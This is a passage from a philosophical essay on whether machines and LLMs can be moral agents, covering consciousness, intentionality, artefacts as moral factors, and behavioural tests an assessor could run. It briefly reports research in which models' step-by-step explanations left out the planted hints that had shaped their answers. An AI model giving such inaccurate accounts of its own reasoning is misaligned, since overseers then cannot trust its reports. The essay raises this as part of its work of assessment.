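1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. To be accountable, it must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong.
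3. Both capacities presuppose consciousness.
4. So a machine can be a moral agent only if it is conscious.

Knowing right from wrong requires understanding moral rules and applying them correctly. It also requires concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and the ability to notice which facts make a rule apply.

Himma acknowledges that none of these abilities is defined in terms of feeling. He supports step 3 mainly by arguing that praise, blame and punishment make sense only as responses to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. That might show that reproaching an unfeeling machine is pointless, but the machine could still know that it had done wrong. People also blame the dead, who can no longer feel shame (although they could when they acted). The conclusion is also conditional, so a conscious machine with the right abilities would pass.

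Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, has a more detailed argument. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves identically, but has no experience. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray a friend, and would feel neither joy nor remorse about it. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble such creatures in some of the jobs they do, and that neither can be a moral agent:

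1. A moral agent governs itself, responds to reasons and is answerable to others.
2. Doing these things in the moral sense requires caring about what is at stake.
3. A being that has never felt pleasure or pain cannot care about anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

She reaches the first premise by considering eight meanings of "autonomy" and discarding those irrelevant to moral agency. For example, she discards the ability to operate without human help, because a tornado has it too.

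Véliz's example for the middle steps is a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. In her view, the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no wish to relieve aching arms and no idea what they feel like. Similarly, if a moral zombie steps off your foot when you tell it that it is hurting you, it is unclear whether it has responded to the reason you gave. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because they know what some pain is like.

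Véliz argues that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are a single class, since nothing without sentience could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. If she is right, Moor's classification needs redrawing, and the machines that other writers call explicit ethical agents all belong in its lower categories.

Some of her evidence, though, concerns inflexibility rather than a lack of feeling. She says nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it, and that a killer robot cannot become a pacifist by thinking about the results of its actions. An LLM can now change its answer when a user gives it an argument, sometimes too readily. Véliz could reply that the argument is just more input. But then machines do not lack the ability to change course, and her case depends almost entirely on the third premise.

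She supports that premise partly by appealing to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments but show little guilt or sympathy. Some philosophers do not count them as full moral agents. She concedes that psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so their case could show at most that moral agency requires moral emotions. Sentience would then be necessary for moral agency because moral emotions require it.

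Véliz also warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and deploy them will escape blame. This is a good reason for caution in a courtroom, but it is not evidence about whether algorithms are moral agents. For example, someone who hires a killer may hope that the killer takes all the blame, but the killer is still a moral agent.

### Four capacities that may not need consciousness

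Jen Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz co-supervised, gives the fullest reply. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), she imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, and asks what part of moral agency the robot would have to lack. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action. On her account, this requires four capacities, and she argues that the team could supply them all.

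**Action.** People drive without noticing every time they press the brake. On the standard philosophical theory, a movement is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way, and many of these mental states involve no feeling. Semler's friend Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, so she takes her passport to Zurich, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and her desire can lead her to find one without her feeling any longing.

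Desires are a harder case than beliefs, because some theories define desire in terms of pleasure. Semler replies that if pleasure comes from getting what we want, it is an effect of the desire and not part of it. This answers a crude version of the theory, but someone could still say that wanting a thing is being disposed to enjoy it. Against that version, Semler has to rely on the more popular view that desires are whatever combines with beliefs to produce action.

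Toddlers act, but they are not moral agents because they do not yet have concepts such as moral wrongness. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. One plausible requirement is being able to recombine concepts, so that anyone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" can also think "cats are cute".

Pain is the obvious difficulty, because a robot that had never felt it would lack part of the concept. But the robot could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler points out that we use this third-person concept when we think about someone else's pain. She thinks the concept is enough for an agent to know its obligations.

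The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares wrongness with the colour red. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw, but he says she cannot grasp why some colours calm people, because that depends on how the colours look. Semler answers that she still has the concept of red, and can learn that blue is calming and even investigate why. Semler seems right that she has the concept. Whether she understands everything that matters about red is a separate question, discussed again under the fourth capacity.

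Suppose Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer one and injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice that the bystander matters morally, count the injury as a reason against the short path, and let that reason guide what he does. He would also have to choose differently if the facts were different, for example if the short path were clear. A robot could do all this using descriptions of injuries and rights, or information about which signals in the nervous system go with pain.

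Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel the pull of a reason. Semler accepts that feelings help people notice moral problems quickly and often guide them well. But people also make moral decisions with detachment, or against their feelings. If we learned that someone had made many thoughtful moral decisions without any influence from her feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

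Someone might follow moral rules perfectly without understanding them. Semler describes what that person would lack using the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of its wrongness, give one in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same for a similar case. These are all reasoning abilities, and none of them obviously requires feeling.

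The main objection is that moral understanding requires empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone else is feeling, and affective empathy is the ability to feel it with them. On one reading, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, which suggests that moral understanding depends on affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or may fail as moral agents because they are poor at governing themselves rationally.

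She adds that moral understanding always goes beyond our own experience. A man can understand the moral significance of what women face at work. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can still understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

But everyone in these examples has felt something, and Véliz requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. Semler admits that there are no known beings with moral understanding but without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why having felt a little pain should turn the knowledge that pain is bad into genuine understanding. She also describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. She doesn't see why we should excuse the zombie.

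The zombie example will persuade only people who are already on her side, because Véliz would deny that the zombie knows any such thing. The request for an explanation is harder to dismiss. One possible answer is that a being that has never suffered knows that people avoid pain but not what is bad about it. That sounds like a gap in understanding, but an agent with this gap might still be a moral agent if it can tell when people are in pain and always takes it seriously.

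### Motivation, and the "true sense" of moral agency

Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs do not move anyone to act morally without sentiments, so a being without feelings would have no moral motivation. Semler replies that people sometimes do something because it is right, or for someone else's sake, regardless of how it makes them feel. Denying this means accepting psychological egoism, the theory that people always act for their own benefit, which most philosophers reject.

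This argument is a little hasty. A follower of Hume can say that sympathy moves us to help a stranger without saying that we help in order to enjoy the sympathy. But Semler's second point does not depend on egoism. If a nonconscious agent can have desires at all, it can desire that other people do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them.

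The last objection is that Semler has described something less than a true moral agent. She argues that her robot fits her definition of one, since it acts for moral reasons and grasps why they matter. Anyone who says that only conscious intentional actions count would have to explain what makes those actions special, and would risk implying that whatever ordinary people do without conscious attention falls outside their moral agency too.

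She accepts that her argument will not persuade defenders of emotion-based theories of responsibility, so she offers two readings of her result. The bolder reading is that the robot meets the standard for moral agency, and the more modest one is that she has shifted the burden of proof to those who say consciousness is necessary. Her argument establishes at most the modest reading.

Semler excludes simple chatbots and writes that there is "a long road ahead" to genuine artificial moral agents. In her thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she goes further and argues that existing AI systems are not agents of any kind, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. So someone who accepts the discontinuity approach can stop requiring consciousness for moral agency and still deny that today's machines are moral agents. But several of the capacities in Semler's account come in degrees,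 and she grants existing systems a minimal level of moral competence, which is closer to what a continuity thinker would expect.

### The argument from commitment

Moor listed intentionality, the aboutness of states such as beliefs, among the features of full ethical agents. Intentionality in this sense is only loosely connected with doing something on purpose. Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes two forms of it. If you see a dog in the yard and think "There is a dog in the yard", your thought has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to you, regardless of how anyone else interprets it. If there is no dog, you are mistaken. A thermometer that displays 22°C has only derived intentionality. Its display is about the temperature because people designed it and read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken.

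Keshet, who works in computer engineering, uses the distinction in an argument about transformers, the type of neural network behind most LLMs:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which actions express commitments that the agent can defend or disown.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
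4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to take actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise fits ordinary practice. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who knocks a friend over during an epileptic seizure. The second and third are plausible enough to grant for the sake of argument. Only the fourth concerns machines, and Keshet supports it mainly by describing how machines work.

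An LLM breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and, in most settings, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Keshet says this "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs without the model choosing between them.

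He is right about that, but little follows from it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a caller asks a hospital's chatbot for a patient's home address and, for simplicity, that the model can only answer "No", with a probability of 98%, or "Yes", with a probability of 2%. The odds of "No" against "Yes" are e^((a − b)/T), where a and b are the scores of the two tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If the odds are 49 to 1 at temperature 1, they fall to the square root of that, 7 to 1, at temperature 2, and the chatbot would give away the address one time in eight. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "No" approaches 100%.

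Changing the temperature changes how often the chatbot gets it wrong, but not the scores. If anything in the model responds to reasons, it will be in the computation that produces the scores. An example would be the scores reversing when the caller is an ambulance crew on its way to the patient. The random draw at the end is not evidence for or against the computation responding to reasons. Keshet needs a separate argument that the computation involves no reasons, and he looks for it in how developers train these models.

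### What next-token training leaves open

Keshet says that the training objective encodes statistical regularities in language, not meaning or truth, and concludes that a model's competence comes from recognising patterns without grasping meaning. Keshet is inferring what the trained system contains from what the training rewards. This overlooks the possibility, which Goldstein and Levinstein raise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), that a model might come to represent the world as a means of predicting text. *Large Language Models* (2023) points out that models already develop representations of sentence structure and of relations between meanings, although nobody explicitly trains them to.

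*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone does not explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. The paper draws a parallel with biologists who tried to explain evolution entirely by the copying of genes. Copying is part of how organisms come about, but biologists also need to study how organisms are organised and what they do in the world.

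A model's training objective does not rule out representations of the world, but it doesn't guarantee them either. In her thesis, Semler notes that a process need not find the best solution to a problem if a worse one will do. For example, evolution gave humans a throat that carries both food and air, which is why people choke. A model might likewise do well enough with shortcuts and memorised text.

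The experiments she reviews give mixed results. One group trained a model on records of the board game Othello and found signs that it tracked the board internally. Researchers who tested a wider range of tasks found such internal models too fragile to count as models of a world. Another team asked LLMs to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. The LLMs did better when the hidden message was a common phrase than when it was an unusual sentence, as one would expect from a system built to predict likely text. These results date from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since then, so the tests are worth repeating, but the old scores are weak evidence about current systems.

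Even a rich set of internal representations might not be about anything outside the model. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this worry with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word is defined only by more Chinese words. Keshet thinks that transformers trained on text are in the same position, because each token's place is determined only by its relations to other tokens.

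Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more optimistic. They hold that an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing through a causal connection, and if its history gives it a function that it can fail to perform. They think training text satisfies the first condition, because people wrote it about real things and its patterns therefore carry information about those things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) develops the related idea that when people use words to refer to things, they leave traces in the relations between words, and that training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations inside a model.

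### Feedback and tools

The second condition depends on a stage of training missing from Keshet's argument. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a separate program learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers that this program scores highly.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such training can change what a system is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy, partly because children played with it but also because the manufacturer improved it as a toy, adding colours and moulds. By contrast, WD-40's maker designed it to displace water and has not reworked the basic product as a lubricant, though many people use it as one. LLMs resemble Play-Doh, since developers rework them to answer questions and give advice.

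Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about truth. If developers reward true answers, the model acquires a function that concerns the world and not just predicting the next word. Its states can then misrepresent the world, as a mistaken thought does. Semler doubts this, because human raters reward answers they believe or prefer, and those answers may be false.

A factory can also test its thermometers against known temperatures and throw away the bad ones, but this does not make the readings mean anything to the thermometers. This objection does not affect Coelho Mollo and Millière's own position, since they expressly do not claim that models understand anything or know what they mean. Their argument therefore weakens Keshet's claim that a model trained on text is cut off from the world, but does not address his demand that the meaning exist for the system itself.

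Patrick Butlin has argued that some systems trained by reward act for reasons in a minimal sense, because they select outputs for their contribution to a goal over time. Semler replies that even if a chatbot does this, it does not act for moral reasons. When human feedback has taught it to avoid sexist answers, it acts at best in accordance with moral reasons, because the training rewarded it for winning human approval.

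That is a fair description of what the training rewarded but, as with human upbringing, it does not show what guides the model now. An assessor would have to test this, for example by checking whether the model gives the same answer to a user who would clearly approve of a sexist one.

Many LLMs also now run as agents that use tools to search for information, run programs and read the results. When an agent runs code that fails, the error message depends on what happened, not on the model's predictions or what a person wrote for its training data. "A closed symbolic domain" therefore no longer accurately describes these agents. Keshet considers models that process images and sound, and cites evidence that text still dominates what they produce, but he does not discuss agents that act and then have to deal with the consequences.

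Semler thinks that adding tools or even a robot body does not solve the problem if next-token prediction still drives everything the system does. She also wants an agent to keep learning after its release, whereas an ordinary LLM's parameters are then fixed, and it does not carry what it picks up in one conversation into the next. Developers can add a memory, but it is an open question whether consulting stored notes would count as learning in her sense.

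### Mechanisms and reasons

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, or produce several solutions and select one. Keshet argues that this is not deliberation, because the same underlying mechanism still produces every token. But a similar argument would apply to people. When someone weighs two job offers, the same underlying mechanism of firing neurons produces every step.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. In their example, which Semler reports, it would be absurd to say that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he cannot rule it out in transformers just by describing their physical or mathematical workings. He has to identify something that brains have and transformers lack.

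Keshet answers four objections in his appendix. The first draws on Dennett's approach of treating a system as if it had beliefs, which Moor recommended for robots. Keshet replies that even if this helps us predict a system, it does not make the system's states meaningful to it. This is reasonable, since people can usefully describe a triangle on a screen as running away from circles.

His reply to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, is less successful. He says matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about how the system is organised internally.

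The third objection comes from compatibilists, who think an action can be free even if it has causes, as long as the causes are of the right kind, such as responsiveness to reasons. Keshet agrees with them about freedom but replies that transformers respond to statistical correlations, not to reasons. This reply repeats his fourth premise without defending it. A system might respond to reasons through a statistical process, just as we do through a chemical one.

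Finally, someone might point out that LLMs can produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without reconciling the two or treating either as binding. This is his best reply because we could check whether a model fails in this way, but it also makes his conclusion depend on how models behave. If a future model detected such conflicts, resolved them and consistently followed the result, Keshet would have to say either that it had begun to make commitments or that inconsistency was never his real objection.

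Semler avoids the redescription fallacy by asking which explanation of a system works better. She agrees that we can describe a system's mechanism and still have good reason to attribute beliefs to it, if the beliefs explain patterns in its behaviour that we would otherwise miss. But she thinks existing LLMs don't behave consistently enough to justify this. That is a better reason than Keshet's for denying that they are agents, though it could stop applying if models improve.

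### What an assessor can check

An assessor can test whether a system has something that works like a stable belief or commitment. She can reword a question without changing its meaning and see whether the answer stays the same. She can change a fact that matters morally, such as who is asking for a patient's address, and see whether the answer changes as it should. She can also start a new session and see whether the system keeps to what it said before.

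A game of twenty questions can test whether a system commits to a choice. A human player picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. Murray Shanahan and colleagues found in 2023 that a chatbot can play without picking one. When they asked it to regenerate its final answer, it could name a different object that also fitted its earlier replies. A system that writes down its choice before the game starts might pass, and the assessor could check what it wrote.

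The reasons a system gives also need checking. When researchers planted misleading hints in prompts, models' step-by-step explanations left out the hints that had influenced their answers. Training records can show whether developers used human feedback, what they rewarded, and whether the system can learn after release.

A philosophical zombie has no phenomenal consciousness but by definition would pass every behavioural test, so no such test can rule out that a system is a zombie. The same problem affects Keshet's notion of intrinsic intentionality if it requires a system's states to mean something to the system itself. He writes that there is no evidence of a first-person perspective in transformers, but he does not say what would count as evidence.

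Philosophers call this the problem of other minds, and it applies to people as well. Each of us directly experiences only one mind. Because other people have bodies like ours and behave as we do when we are hurt, we assume that they feel pain too. A machine does not have such a body, and its words are weaker evidence than a person's. A chatbot trained on what people have written about their feelings may say that it is in pain only because a person would have written that. Its denial is no better as evidence, since developers can train it to deny having feelings. Véliz concedes that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but adds that she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing either.

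Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms are sentient, while Semler puts it on anyone who says that moral agents have to be. An assessor can accept both demands by requiring evidence before recording a system as conscious, and by not treating its apparent lack of consciousness as settling whether it is a moral agent. If the system contradicts its commitments from one session to the next, the assessor can conclude that it is not a moral agent without resolving the dispute. If it passed every check, that would count strongly in favour of moral agency on Semler's view, but on Véliz's view it would still not be a moral agent unless it could feel. Further behavioural tests would not show which of them was right.

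## How machines do morally relevant things without moral agency

A computer can hurt people whether or not it is conscious. For example, it can send a wrong signal that switches off a patient's life-support machine. The discontinuity approach therefore needs to explain how a machine's actions can matter morally when the machine is not a moral agent. Deborah Johnson and Philip Brey each offer an explanation.

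### Johnson's moral entities

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), complains that the debate allows only two positions: either computers are moral agents, or morality concerns only the people who use them. She argues for a third, which is that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She starts from five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action on standard theories:

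1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
2. Something happens outwardly, such as the movement of an arm.
3. The mental states cause the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

The life-support case meets the last four conditions, if we set aside whether the computer's internal states are mental. A change inside the computer causes a signal, the signal stops the machine, and the patient suffers.

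Johnson thinks computers fail the first condition, mainly because they have no intendings. Suppose John and Jack both believe Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and both have a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not. John has an intending that Jack lacks, and Johnson says it comes from John's freedom. She argues that even if someone could describe a computer's states as beliefs and desires, the computer would still have no intendings that came from freedom.

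This is the weaker half of her paper. She considers the reply that some neural networks are not deterministic either, and answers that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. That is a reason to suspend judgement, but she concludes that computers "can never be" independent moral agents. She also assumes that moral responsibility requires behaviour that is not determined, which compatibilists deny.

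Johnson distinguishes artefacts from natural objects because people design artefacts to respond to particular inputs in particular ways. Johnson observes that philosophers have grouped the two together because both behave mechanically. A search engine's designers set it up to turn typed words into a list of results, although they didn't specify every list. Johnson calls this built-in directedness the system's intentionality. It is closer to the derived intentionality of Keshet's thermometer than to the intrinsic kind he requires of a moral agent. Computer systems also have efficacy, the power to produce effects, and unlike sticks, they were designed to have it.

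### A landmine and a computer worm

Johnson argues that a computer system's designer, the system itself and its user all contribute to whatever the system does. Her simplest example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle. Many years later a child steps on it and dies.

The designer built the mine to explode under any pressure above a certain level, and the soldiers chose the field. The mine exploded long after both had finished their part. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off, whereas no one's intentions explain a rockfall.

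Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each. It learns which techniques work on which machines, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Like Hew, she does not think learning separates a program from the people behind it, and she adds that their ignorance just means they took a risk. Someone who releases a program because it will find new methods can hardly use their failure to foresee those methods as an excuse.

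She goes too far when she says that the designer, the program and the user "acted as one". By her own first condition, killing the child was not an action, because nobody intended to kill the child. It is simpler to say that the soldiers acted when they laid the mine, and that the child's death was a result. The mine's design still matters on this description, which doesn't require a composite actor that nobody could question or punish.

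### Speed bumps and seat belts

Scholars in an older tradition argue that technologies mediate human action by changing what people perceive and do. In *The Sociology of a Few Mundane Artifacts* (1992), the sociologist Bruno Latour describes a seat belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. Latour cannot drive without it, and he says that he, the car, its engineers and the police together "are making me be moral". Latour (2022) makes a similar point about the speed bump, also known as a "sleeping policeman", and adds that artefacts enable as well as force people to act.

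In *Materializing Morality* (2006), the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek explains that designers influence people's behavior through objects by anticipating how people will use them and building instructions for that use into the material. Latour calls this delegation. For example, designers delegate to a speed bump the job of keeping drivers from going too fast.

Artefacts can lead people to behave well without a moral reason. According to a FutureLearn course page on Latour, a speed bump changes the driver's goal from not endangering people to protecting the car's suspension. Pedestrians are just as safe, but the driver may not be thinking about them. *How artefacts influence our actions* explains such effects by how facts about artefacts change people's reasons. This also helps explain why artefacts sometimes fail to influence anyone. A driver in a hired off-road vehicle, for example, has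 little reason to worry about the suspension.

Magnani (2005), in *Technological Artifacts as Moral Carriers and Mediators*, calls external things that take over some of people's moral work "moral mediators". One example is the numbered tickets customers take at a bakery, which keep the queue orderly without anyone having to remember who came first. He calls artefacts agents of moral actions but says that they have no free will and are not responsible, so his disagreement with Johnson here is mostly about the word "agent".

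Verbeek went further and concluded that "moral agency is distributed over both humans and technological artefacts". One of his examples is the ultrasound scan, which changes how people see a foetus by presenting it as a potential patient. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, accept that technologies have such effects but deny that influence amounts to agency. A path through an Alpine valley steers walkers, but nobody thinks the path intends anything. The Pope partly shapes many people's moral opinions, but he and they are still separate beings.

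Peterson and Spahn's Weak Neutrality Thesis holds that artefacts are never moral agents and never responsible, but can change the moral evaluation of what people do. They imagine a terrorist pressing a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nobody is hurt. The terrorist's intention is the same in both cases, but the presence of the bomb makes a moral difference.

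"Neutrality" is an odd name for this view, which is quite close to that of Johnson, who says landmines are "far from neutral". Peterson and Spahn also warn that a theory of how artefacts affect people's options may apply equally to storms and volcanoes. Johnson can answer that people design mines but not storms or volcanoes, so we can ask why a mine's makers didn't include a timer to disarm it.

### Brey's structural ethics

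Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, examines the theories that call ordinary artefacts moral agents. His targets include Latour, Verbeek and a 2004 paper by Powers and Johnson herself, which treated the speed bump as a moral agent two years before she denied that computers were moral agents. He judges a concept by what it brings out and what it hides. Calling a speed bump a moral agent brings out something true, because a bump and a police officer can enforce the same speed limit. He thinks that it hides more than it shows:

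- **Intentions.** It is false that a car slowed down because the bump intended it to. The people who designed and installed the bump intended it.
- **Deliberation.** We can give a person arguments, but we can only rebuild or remove a speed bump.
- **Responsibility.** We expect people to defend what they do, and we praise or blame them for it. If "moral agent" also covers speed bumps, the term no longer tells us who has to answer for anything.

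The second point is less secure now that people can argue with LLMs. Brey partly anticipated this by suggesting the name "quasi-moral agents" for systems that can deliberate about moral questions, explain their decisions and take feedback. He denies them full moral agency because they lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain, so here he relies on claims that Semler and others dispute.

Structural ethics, his alternative to calling artefacts agents, doesn't rely on those claims. It studies how networks of people and things produce good or bad outcomes, and how people could rearrange those networks. Anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour is a moral factor. People are moral factors too, so calling a machine a moral factor doesn't settle whether it is also an agent.

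Moral factors can be positive or negative relative to some principle, and they can be intentional or accidental. For safe driving, a speed bump is a positive intentional factor, and a pothole that slows cars is a positive accidental one. Oil that someone pours on the road to cause crashes is a negative intentional factor. Brey also separates factors that influence behaviour from those that affect outcomes directly. A flashing dashboard light gets drivers to wear their seat belts. A computer network that gives extra bandwidth to random users makes the distribution less fair without changing how anyone behaves.

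Brey applies this analysis to surveillance cameras in a public space. To find out whether the cameras protect people's privacy, an assessor has to look at the software, the operators, the rules they follow, and who can enter the room with the screens. A lock on the door of that room might be the best remedy for a weakness in the software. Brey assigns responsibility only to human beings, and he thinks the analysis also helps to assign it when many people contributed to an outcome.

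The category of accidental factors is too broad, though, because it includes any artefact whose effects neither its designers nor its users intended. A video recommender that shows a child something frightening falls into the same category as the pothole, even if the company knew this was likely. Johnson's account corrects this by tracing the recommender back to the people who built it and put it in front of children, and to the risks they accepted. An assessor can use Brey's method to trace how an outcome came about and Johnson's to find the people behind each artefact.

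### Does an action need an agent?

Brey accepts the standard definition of action, under which even breathing does not count because we do not do it intentionally. If machines have no intentions, calling anything they do an "ethically relevant action" looks like a contradiction.

This objection to the wording is fair, because on this definition machines behave rather than act. But people also say that acid acts on metal or that a brake acts on a wheel, without implying that acid or brakes have intentions. "Ethically relevant action" uses the word in this weaker sense, and the discontinuity approach could replace "action" with "behaviour" without changing its claim.

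The weaker sense causes trouble when someone uses it to support a conclusion that needs the stronger one. A commentary on AIhub raises the same worry as Véliz, that calling machines moral agents helps people escape responsibility. One precaution is to rewrite the claim without the verb "decided". For example, "The system decided to refuse her mortgage, so the bank is not responsible" may sound plausible, but the argument is obviously bad when rewritten as "The system's output was a refusal and the bank acted on it, so the bank is not responsible."

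### Production and voluntary action

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, draw a sharper distinction based on Aristotle's account of voluntary action. For Aristotle, a voluntary act originates in an agent who knows what they are doing. We judge the act by what the agent does, with what intention, and in what circumstances. A politician who gives to the poor to be photographed outwardly acts like a generous person but deserves less credit.

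Sison and Redín combine this with Aristotle's distinction between action and production. Production aims at something separate from the activity, such as a chair. A chair is good if it meets the standard for chairs, and the carpenter's motives don't matter. Motives matter in action, because acting generously, for example, is partly a way of becoming a generous person. They argue that machines can only be instruments of production. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is reliable, and calling it honest is like a child calling a favourite doll "good". They think Moor encourages this mistake by classifying machines as "ethical" when they are merely safe or reliable.

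The distinction between production and voluntary action gives an assessor a good reason to judge a machine's output without judging its character, but it does not prove that machines only produce. One activity can be both, as when a baker makes bread and cheats customers over its weight. Sison and Redín exclude machines from voluntary action by relying on a theory of the soul that they admit is empirically unverifiable, and on the claim that machines cannot depart from their algorithms. That claim fits a cash machine better than an LLM, because nobody wrote explicit rules for the LLM's answers. The product is also harder to identify in some cases, such as a chatbot's conversation with a grieving widow, which does not leave her with a separate object like a chair.

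Other philosophers use much thinner notions of agency. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a real moral agent without being a person. Among other things, the robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and its behaviour must be impossible to explain without ascribing to it some "intention" to do good or harm. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders go further by dropping the requirement of moral responsibility.

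Suppose a care robot leaves a patient lying on the floor. An Aristotelian and someone with a thin notion of agency could agree on every fact about the robot and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. The thin notion is more useful than the Aristotelian one for picking out a machine that someone needs to monitor, repair or switch off. But it leaves out some of what blame requires, so meeting it does not establish that a machine deserves blame. The Aristotelian notion is better suited to that question.

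### Three separate judgements

When something goes wrong, people often run together three judgements that need different evidence. An assessor should answer these questions separately:

1. **Was the outcome bad?** This depends on what happened to the people affected. Nobody's intentions come into it, and a pothole can produce a bad outcome as easily as a computer can.
2. **Did the system break a norm?** The assessor must name the norm, which might be a law, a hospital's rule or a moral principle, and compare it with what the system did. "The system broke a norm" means that its behaviour failed a standard that people apply to it. It need not have understood the standard.
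3. **Is someone to blame?** This depends on what particular people did, what they knew or should have found out, and what they could have done differently.

The second question is difficult when the norm mentions intention, as in a rule against deliberately misleading customers. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes without granting the system personhood, consciousness or moral standing. A court could then find that the conduct broke such a rule and still hold people responsible for it.

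Suppose that a hospital's chatbot may give out a patient's address only to callers who have passed an identity check. The answers can come apart in several ways:

| What happens | Bad outcome? | Norm broken by the system? | Someone to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stalker uses a nurse's stolen login to pass the check, gets the address and attacks the patient | Yes | No | The stalker |
| The chatbot skips the check, but the caller is an ambulance crew that saves the patient | No | Yes | Only if someone should have caught the fault |
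| A fault that careful testing did not reveal gives the address to the wrong caller, and the patient has to move house | Yes | Yes | Possibly nobody |
| The hospital puts the chatbot into service without testing it, and nothing goes wrong | No | No | Whoever skipped the tests |

No answer in the table follows automatically from another. In the third case, the hospital should repair the chatbot and help the patient even if nobody deserves blame. In the fourth, good luck does not excuse the people who took the risk.

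Someone who thinks the chatbot is a moral agent can use the same three questions. Their answers to the first two would not need to change. For the third, they would add the chatbot to those who might be to blame, and would then have to show that it meets the conditions for blame.

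## Whether a good enough simulation counts as moral agency

Suppose the hospital's chatbot improves. For two years it turns away the wrong callers, makes sensible exceptions for ambulance crews, and explains its refusals in terms that the hospital's ethics committee finds convincing. It now shows simulated moral agency, which is behaviour that reliably resembles a moral agent's, including the reasons given, whatever lies behind it. Someone impressed by this record might make either of two claims:

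- The strong claim is that a sufficiently robust simulation of moral agency is moral agency, so the chatbot is now a moral agent.
- The modest claim is that such a simulation is good enough for the hospital to use, although the chatbot is not a moral agent.

The discontinuity approach conflicts only with the strong claim. Fossa comes close to the modest claim when he says that engineers need only a resemblance in outputs. But the approach doesn't require the modest claim. A person who accepts the approach might hold that only someone who can answer for the decision should send a defendant to prison, however good a machine's record is.

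### Moral agents without minds

The best-known case for counting machines as moral agents comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They start from the fact that any description of a system picks out some features and ignores others. A railway timetable, for example, records when a train reaches each station but not what the train weighs. They call such a choice of features a level of abstraction. A system is an agent at a given level if it has three properties there:

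1. Interactivity: it changes state in response to a stimulus.
2. Autonomy: it can also change state without a stimulus.
3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

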